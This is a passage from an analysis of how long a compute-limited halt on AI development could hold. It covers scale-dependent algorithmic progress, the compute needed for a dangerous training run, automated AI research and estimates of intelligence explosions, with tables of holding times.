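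This small difference in exponents leads to a large difference in the compute needed. A transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute to reach the weakest performance tested, and a twenty-sixth to reach a better level. The fitted curves imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. By contrast, undoing four later refinements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent, so those refinements helped only a little, and by nearly the same amount at every size.

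The other major scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided compute between bigger models and more text. Before 2022, they followed a formula that made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Correcting it made little difference to the compute needed for small training runs but cut it nearly tenfold for the largest. This correction and the transformer together account for 91 percent of the measured efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, on a logarithmic scale.

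As a result, algorithms can appear to improve even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose developers adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only enlarged their training runs. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. In one example from the study, the same series of models improves 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. A cap on the size of training runs would stop this apparent progress immediately.

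The size of the effect at commercial scale is uncertain. The baseline in the November 2026 revision's sensitivity analysis is a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives a total as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

Forethought used the study's original figures to estimate progress with training compute held constant. It found that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if training runs grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold if they stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that constant size, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with every eight months in the standard estimate. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the change from LSTMs to transformers, which improved efficiency about 28-fold at 10^17 FLOP and more at 10^18. All other changes therefore improved efficiency less than sixfold in eight years.

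The next table converts several such figures into holding times for the small actor. For one of them, Byrnes guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better learning methods, excluding the transformer, have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018.

| What counts as algorithmic progress | Progress per year | Holding time |
|---|---|---|
| All pre-training gains as training runs grew | 3× | 7.8 years |
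| Gains at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, 2017–2025 | 1.9× | 13 years |
| Byrnes's guess for learning methods other than the transformer | 1.3× | 32 years |
| Gains at a fixed 10^18 FLOP without the transformer | At most 1.24× | At least 40 years |
| Gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | 98 years |

A small actor would already be using transformers when the halt began, so it could not gain from adopting them. The rates that exclude the transformer are therefore more relevant, unless somebody invents an equally important successor. But these rates also leave out much of the progress from better data and nearly all of the progress from post-training, so the true rate is probably higher.

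The two mechanisms can also combine. If algorithms useful to a small actor were improving only 1.9× a year before a compute freeze, the gradual slowdown in research described earlier would lengthen the wait from 13 years to about 36.

### How far the pattern extends

Josephson and a team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion from a separate set of tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, describes adding known improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The team's preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), reports that methods whose benefit depends on scale either did not help the small model or slightly harmed it. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory, so it had little value in the small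 models of 2019 but became important as models grew.

Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of cumulative past gains to methods that depend on scale. That figure comes mostly from a reading of the literature, and the transformer and its derivatives account for nearly all of it. The final training run of the more recent DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, but Josephson thinks the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. Sixteen chips would need 20 years to supply even that many chip-hours.

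Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few experiments are as large as frontier runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show which methods will work at scale. That reply applies more to a halt with a 16-chip limit than to a freeze, under which companies could keep running experiments of their current size.

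How far the pattern extends beyond pre-training is unknown. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models also depends on scale. This training rewards a model for correct answers, so it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Small models also seem to stop improving sooner, though nobody has measured the effect cleanly. Some evidence on data points the other way. Filtering out poor text may help small training runs but not very large ones, which would favour a small actor.

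A commenter on the online post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, citing Forethought's notes, claims that over 90 percent of algorithmic progress follows from growing compute. This is close to the 91 percent share in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but that share covers only pre-training and measures how much two inventions gained from larger runs, which does not show that the larger runs caused the inventions. Another commenter found the argument partly convincing but weaker than it appears.

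*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that frontier progress came mainly from larger training runs, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, counting both shared improvements and those specific to particular developers and models. The frontier result is the better guide to a small actor's progress under a halt, because that actor needs a capability that nobody has reached.

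### Cheap inventions

The main evidence against a large slowdown is that many important methods took very little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more than eight H100s. A limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would also have allowed about half of them to be developed.

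The transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips from 2016. Sixteen H100s could repeat all the published experiments in under two hours. So a method can take little compute to discover even if most of its value appears later, in much larger runs. A compute cap would prevent people from getting the full benefit of such a method but would not necessarily prevent them from discovering it.

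A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a model. Some still required many chips at once, such as ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many processors, which used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

These figures understate how much compute research takes. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed ideas and much of the later testing to confirm that methods work at scale. The compute used for a typical innovation also grew about 2.5× a year. If that trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about five years. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more.

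They might also choose different problems under a halt. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most favourable case for a halt with the equation

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until training runs grow, so a halt would stop progress completely. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers found methods suited to large runs precisely because their runs were growing. If compute were limited for a long time, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Barnett expects a similar shift. If they are right, past progress at a fixed size underestimates what would happen during a halt.

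### Inputs that grew together

No historical episode shows what happens to modern AI research when compute stops growing. Compute and staff at the leading companies increased together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to algorithmic progress or whether one could replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They report the result as an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means companies can readily replace compute with labour and 0 means they need the two in fixed proportions.

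When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in the ordinary way, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.6, which implies that more researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. The same data support opposite predictions about a halt, and they could not establish which model was right.

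They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. A wrong but constant ratio would not change the elasticities, but a ratio that shifted over time could badly distort the result for large experiments.

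Even with zero elasticity, a halt would be less effective than it first seems. In that model, researchers need more compute each year because frontier models keep growing and experiments must grow with them. Under a halt, the largest models would stay the same size, so a fixed stock of chips would support as many useful experiments as before.

Forethought argues that if most algorithmic improvements depend on scale, a firm cap on training runs would work better than MIRI assumed, and governments would have less need to ban research. Plan A would then face more difficulty, because it would let training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while governments tried to hold algorithms back, and methods that depend on scale become easier to notice as runs grow. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the transformer. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer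 might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, so researchers could hardly miss it.

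## How AI systems that do AI research change the estimates

In most of the calculations so far, people do the research and use chips to run experiments. Once AI systems can do the research, the chips can run the researchers too. A company that gets no new chips can still gain research labour every month, because more efficient software lets its existing chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

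If a halt begins before AI systems can do AI research, it stops experiments from growing, and the only research input that can still grow is human labour, which grows slowly. Once AI systems can do the research, limiting training runs is not enough, because finished models in the data centres can continue the work. Governments would also have to limit what people use those models for.

MIRI's draft agreement would let owners keep running existing models. Its ban on algorithm research would presumably cover research by AI systems too, but inspectors would have to know what a running model was working on, since the same coding assistant can repair a bank's software or search for better training methods. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on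 chips that nobody monitors effectively. Even a rule about which models staff may use therefore needs audited records of what the company's chips are doing.

### When progress accelerates without new chips

Whether a software intelligence explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips depends on *r*, the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

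Suppose software has just become twice as good, so the same chips supply twice as much AI labour. If *r* is 1.2, doubling software quality again requires cumulative effort to grow 1.8-fold. Because labour has doubled, this takes less time than the last doubling. If *r* is 0.7, cumulative effort has to grow 2.7-fold, so the next doubling takes longer than the last, even with twice the labour.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper, adds this feedback to the research production function described earlier. It splits research input *E* into labour *L* and experiment compute *C*:

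*E* = *L*^*α* × *C*^(1−*α*)

With compute fixed and labour growing in proportion to software efficiency *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*αλ*−*β*). Progress therefore accelerates if *r*, the ratio *αλ*/*β*, is greater than 1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* is *αλ*, the extent to which extra labour speeds up research.

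Forethought's simulations begin when AI can fully automate AI research. The paper defines this as replacing every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. It estimates that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimates that software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 before reaching its limits.

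| Progress from software alone, in years at the recent overall pace | Chance of happening within a year | Chance of happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little faith in the exact numbers. The limit on software is largely a guess. The model also assumes software had been doubling every three months, or 16× a year, faster than most published estimates. A slower starting rate would make the explosion take longer.

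The same equations show what automated research could do to a halt that leaves it alone. Suppose that companies keep running AI researchers on their existing chips, and that every new method reaches the small actor in the earlier example, who needs a 5,000-fold gain. Ignoring the limits on software, the holding time is

(5,000^*q* − 1) / (8 × *q* × ln *a*), where *q* = *p*(1/*r* − 1)

The 8 is Forethought's median for the initial speed-up. The table assumes that *p* is 0.3.

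| *r* | Holding time if algorithms had improved 3× a year | Holding time if algorithms had improved 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.7 | 21 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 5 months |
| 3.6 | 5 months | 3 months |

If progress stayed steady, the halt would hold for 7.8 years at 3× and 3.7 years at 10×. Automated research shortens this to less than two years even if *r* is 0.7 and there is no explosion, because the initial speed-up closes most of the gap before progress slows. The halt lasts for many years only near the bottom of Forethought's range for *r*, where ideas get harder to find very quickly. So an *r* too low for an explosion would not be enough to protect a halt that let AI systems continue the research. The size of the initial speed-up matters at least as much as *r*, and it depends on how far labour can make up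 for a shortage of experiments.

### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

Sceptics of an explosion argue that AI research is empirical. Millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same chips, and they would need more tests for each discovery as the easy ideas ran out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

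*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is labour, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/*ρ*).

| *ρ* | Fastest possible software progress with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
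| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI made this argument using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.4. At that value, it expects an explosion to end before software becomes ten times more efficient. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. And researchers ultimately need experiments, which take less compute as algorithms improve, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the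 size of the largest models count, and that a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of those. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

The reply about cheaper experiments seems the most convincing, because it drops the assumption that an essential input stays fixed. But the evidence is inconclusive, since the study of four AI companies described earlier gave opposite results depending on whether it counted chips or near-frontier experiments. Forethought thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a shortage of compute matters only late in an intelligence explosion. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

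The formula's ceiling on the pace of progress is proportional to compute, so a halt that takes away 90 percent of the chips used for research lowers it tenfold. At a *ρ* of −0.4, the fastest possible progress falls from six times today's pace to about half of today's pace. If there is no ceiling, losing the chips still slows progress, because they run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. With AI doing nearly all the work, a 90 percent cut reduces both inputs tenfold and therefore the pace tenfold, or somewhat less if the lost researchers were duplicating each other's work. A halt that removes chips from research would thus slow progress whichever side is right about *ρ*, but a freeze that only stops new chips might not.

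### How much AI already speeds up research

The best measurement of AI's contribution so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3× or 3×.

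The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

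Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The findings cover one company and mainly tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful for judging whether a shortage of experiments limits AI researchers.

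A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Training compute supplies part of all progress and has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
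3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, which raises the required gain to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. Their reports are the only independent check on the calculation, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used different data to estimate a lower bound. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa thinks this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

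If Cotra is roughly right, the estimate of a fourfold slowdown from a compute freeze no longer fits present conditions. That estimate assumed that compute supplied about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. If compute triples in a year while labour grows tenfold, and the two matter equally, compute's share is

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 10) = 32 percent

A freeze on experiment compute would then leave about two-thirds of the growth in effort instead of 30 percent. The freeze would slow research more than this figure implies, because some of the new labour comes from additional chips and newly trained models, which it would also stop. Still, the slowdown would be much smaller than the one estimated for a freeze that began before AI did much of the research.

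### The forecast of automated researchers in 2027

METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now speeds up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4 percent even in their most aggressive forecast.

Kokotajlo and the other forecasters in his group all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

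| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in Anthropic's record of which tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in the gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

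These methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. The first date comes from a model that had just failed badly, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why. That date moves later if the model's runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. The precise dates therefore deserve little confidence, but all four methods put automated research less than two years away.

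Governments may therefore already have missed the chance to start a halt before AI contributes much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In the AI Futures Project's earlier runs, the late freeze gained about four years and began more than a year before the Automated Coder arrived. A halt agreed in late 2027 might begin after AI had taken over the research entirely.

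### What short delays and partial limits buy

The milder restraints described earlier gain little time, and none is a full halt. Under each one, companies would keep adding chips, running experiments and using AI for research.

Amodei proposed waiting before using new models for research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated how much this would delay superintelligence, and Lifland calculated its effect on two earlier milestones. Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

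| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If AI's contribution to research labour grows tenfold a year, a model 60 days older supplies about a third less labour. Research then slows by 17 percent, assuming labour and experiments matter equally. Under the same assumptions, a 14-day wait slows it by 4 percent. The delays add up over successive generations because each new model starts work late, which delays its successor. This is why a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about 120 days.

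Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run gains even less time, two to three days by an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low. Researchers keep working in the meantime, and the postponed run can use whatever they discover. The postponement would hardly affect the small actor or a covert project if either were waiting for those discoveries.

The 15 percent cap on capabilities research gains about a year because it restricts more of the work than a waiting period does. Capabilities research, as Larsen and Dean use the term, includes running experiments, preparing data, training more capable models, and running AI systems for any of these purposes. The cap therefore reduces both experiments and AI labour, whereas a waiting period leaves compute unchanged.

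In their example, an unrestrained company spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15 percent cap would cut that compute 4.4-fold. By the AI Futures Project's rule for experiment compute, having less compute for experiments would alone immediately slow algorithmic research 1.8-fold. But the cap is a share of the company's total compute, so the amount it allows grows as the company adds chips. If the company triples its chips every year, its compute for capabilities will return to the pre-cap level after 16 months. A halt that also stopped the supply of new chips would prevent this.

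In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo expect a compute cap to slow research immediately, while limits on which models companies may use internally for research have more effect in the long term. They would ideally combine the two. Besides a waiting period, they consider a ban on using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. This would weaken the feedback behind an explosion, because better models would no longer mean better AI researchers, although more efficient software could still let companies run more copies of the permitted models.

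## How much compute a dangerous training run needs

Every holding time in the earlier examples depends on an assumed danger threshold, *D*, which nobody has measured. Measuring it directly would mean training ever larger models until one proved catastrophically dangerous. Barnett points out that nobody can predict a system's capabilities before it is trained, and that nobody knows how to test whether a trained system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

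The threshold also depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes models that can cause a catastrophe directly, models that can substantially help build such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. An AI that automates AI research could meet this definition well before any AI could take over the world, so it gives a lower threshold than a definition limited to direct harm.

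### How much an error in the threshold matters

In the formula, a tenfold increase in *D* adds ln 10 / ln *a* years to the holding time. That is 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, one year at 10×, and 0.56 years at 60×. The table shows the effect for a small actor with 16 H100s. The last column assumes that research effort had been growing 1.6× a year and that all research inputs then stop growing.

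| Danger threshold (FLOP) | Holding time at 3× | At 10× | At 60× | At 3× before the halt, with research inputs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | 2 years |
| 10^25 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | 9 years |
| 10^26 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 29 years |
| 10^27 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years | 82 years |
| 10^28 | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years | 230 years |

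A tenfold error in the compute a dangerous training run needs changes the estimate of how long a halt could hold by at most a couple of years if progress is steady. If progress slows during the halt, the same error can change the estimate by decades, because the actor has to make the last tenfold gain when research is slowest. The most optimistic estimates are therefore the most sensitive to the compute requirement, which nobody knows.

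### Starting from the largest training runs

One way to set the threshold is to estimate how much more compute a dangerous run would need than the largest runs so far. Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, is the largest run that Epoch AI lists, but Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that the New York Times puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, up from 1.8×10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018.

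In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each taken under 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) worried about Plan A's proposal to make new algorithms public. The proposal assumes that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumes, hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a month, and 10,000 could do so in ten months.

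Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replied in the same discussion that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest public models, the Fable series, having used more than 10^26, and guesses 3×10^26 for the first of them. Newer methods might reach the same level with a third of that. Nesov guesses 1.5×10^27 for the larger model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January.

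A compute figure is ambiguous unless it specifies the precision of the operations. Many chips perform twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations a second, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. This ambiguity could change the estimated holding time by 8 to 16 months at 3× a year.

To get from these runs to a threshold, one also needs a view of when danger would arrive without a halt. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the first dangerous model would otherwise appear *n* years from now, its developers would have 5^*n* times as much compute as today and algorithms *a*^*n* times as efficient. With today's algorithms, the threshold is therefore

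*D* = today's largest run × (5*a*)^*n*

The next table applies this to the small actor, taking 10^27 FLOP as today's largest run.

| Years until a dangerous model without a halt | Threshold at 3× | Holding time at 3× | Threshold at 10× | Holding time at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 7.8 years | 10^27 | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 1.5×10^28 | 10 years | 5×10^28 | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 2×10^29 | 13 years | 2.5×10^30 | 7.1 years |
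| 5 | 8×10^32 | 20 years | 3×10^35 | 12 years |

If dangerous AI is close, a halt would therefore hold for less time. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 corresponds to the first two rows, if such a system counts as dangerous. The calculation assumes that progress without a halt would continue at a constant rate. If AI systems sped up research, developers would make more progress in each of those years, and the threshold in today's terms would be higher.

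Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a dangerous level of loss would be almost as hard to identify as a dangerous amount of compute.

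### Extrapolating scaling laws

In 2023, when the largest training runs used about 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI tried to calculate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its method, the Direct Approach, asks when a model could write a scientific paper that an expert judge could not distinguish from a human's. The calculation starts from a scaling law:

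prediction error = *E* + 306 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *M*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, *M* is the amount of training text in tokens (short pieces of words), and *E* is the error that no model can avoid. The smaller the remaining error, the more text a judge has to read to recognise the model. Epoch AI guessed that this amount should be between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80 percent interval). It also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge would.

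Small changes in these guesses greatly change the compute estimate. Under this scaling law, halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times as much compute. The interval for the judge's reading alone therefore spans about 13 orders of magnitude in compute, a range that algorithmic progress at 3× a year would take 28 years to cover.

Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper bound, since developers might find a way to achieve good reasoning with less compute than imitating human writing takes. It shifted its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP to allow for this. The model, combined with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80 percent interval from 2025 to 2084.

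The method is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning to training, which rewards correct answers instead of imitation, and a system could be dangerous without writing like a human scientist. The method also gives an upper bound, which is little help to governments because they need to know the smallest run that could be dangerous.

### Comparing training with a human lifetime

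Epoch AI likened its forecast to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 work on "biological anchors", which used biology to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need. One such estimate starts from the computing power needed to match a human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave a central estimate of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. At that rate, learning from birth to adulthood over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, would take about 10^24 FLOP.

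This figure, 10^24 operations, is also the line above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban all training. The match is a coincidence, because Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, chose the line by looking at existing models. But it suggests that the line might not be safe if algorithms become much better. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would perform that many operations in five years.

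If Carlsmith's estimate is right, the comparison is evidence that a system can learn to think at a human level with about 10^24 FLOP, but not that anyone knows how to build one. By 2025, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP, or ten human lifetimes of computation, and none had matched people at everything. The 10^24 figure is closer to a level that *D* might fall to as algorithms improve. It is not an estimate of *D* itself, which depends on the algorithms available when the halt begins. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, *D* would fall to 10^24 in 6.3 years if better algorithms reduced it by a factor of 3 each year, or in three years if they reduced it by a factor of 10.

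The brain's lifetime compute is not a proven minimum either, because evolution had to build brains from living cells on a small energy budget and may not have found the most efficient way to learn. The small actor in the worked example succeeds only if a dangerous run needs as little as 2×10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the lifetime figure. If no algorithm could learn more efficiently than a brain, its 16 chips could not complete a dangerous run in a year.

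The lifetime figure may also be too low, because a newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by evolution, and the calculation leaves out the compute needed to find that structure. A catastrophe might also require more than one adult's abilities. Carlsmith's range for the brain is about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks but would need 500 years for 10^26.

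### Starting from released weights

A small actor that starts from released weights needs compute only for further training, and the best released models are not far behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on tests of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test the same model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

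How much compute a developer saves by starting from a released model depends on what that model lacks. If a dangerous model needs a far larger first stage of training, the saving is small. DeepSeek-V3's 3×10^24 FLOP would cover only 0.3 percent of a 10^27 FLOP run. But if the released model already has the necessary knowledge and lacks only skills that reinforcement learning could add, its original developer has already done most of the computation.

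| Further training needed, as a share of a 10^27 FLOP run | Holding time at 3× | Holding time at 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 1% | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.1% | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.02% or less | None | None |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. MIRI's draft allows for this uncertainty by setting a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. However, 16 H100s can reach that limit in six months, so a small actor would face a legal barrier but not a physical one.

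The size of this head start depends on when the halt begins. If open models stay about half a year behind, a halt that starts a year later leaves small actors with weights a year more advanced.

### A new paradigm that needs little compute

The threshold could also fall sharply if researchers found a different way to build AI. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes predicts that a future paradigm will replace large language models and need "very little compute" to reach human-level general intelligence. Byrnes expects such AI to learn more like a human brain and not to depend on training data for its abilities.

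Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden. He thinks people working on a particular approach to machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. His example is language models, whose learning methods he thinks have improved little since the transformer. If a new paradigm followed the same pattern, it would become efficient soon after its discovery. Training runs that need little compute would speed this up further by letting researchers test ideas quickly. Byrnes does not consider the history of language models strong evidence for this view, and says he is not an expert on them.

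On this account, a halt could look secure for years and then fail within months. If today's methods improved slowly, the small actor would have to wait a long time, but a single publication describing a new method could end that wait. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of actors could then train superintelligence from scratch. If the new method needed only 10^22 FLOP, the low end of the range for a human lifetime, each of them could do it with 16 chips in less than three weeks.

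A reader defending Plan A replied that about 90 percent of past algorithmic progress depended on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery. But the evidence for that figure comes from language models, so it may not hold for a method that works on a different principle, and even the transformer took little compute to invent. A better reason to doubt that a small laboratory would find such a method is that academics have studied brain-inspired learning on small computers for decades without finding one. *AI 2040* accepts that a new paradigm, once discovered, would immediately reach any covert project and that nobody could undo this.

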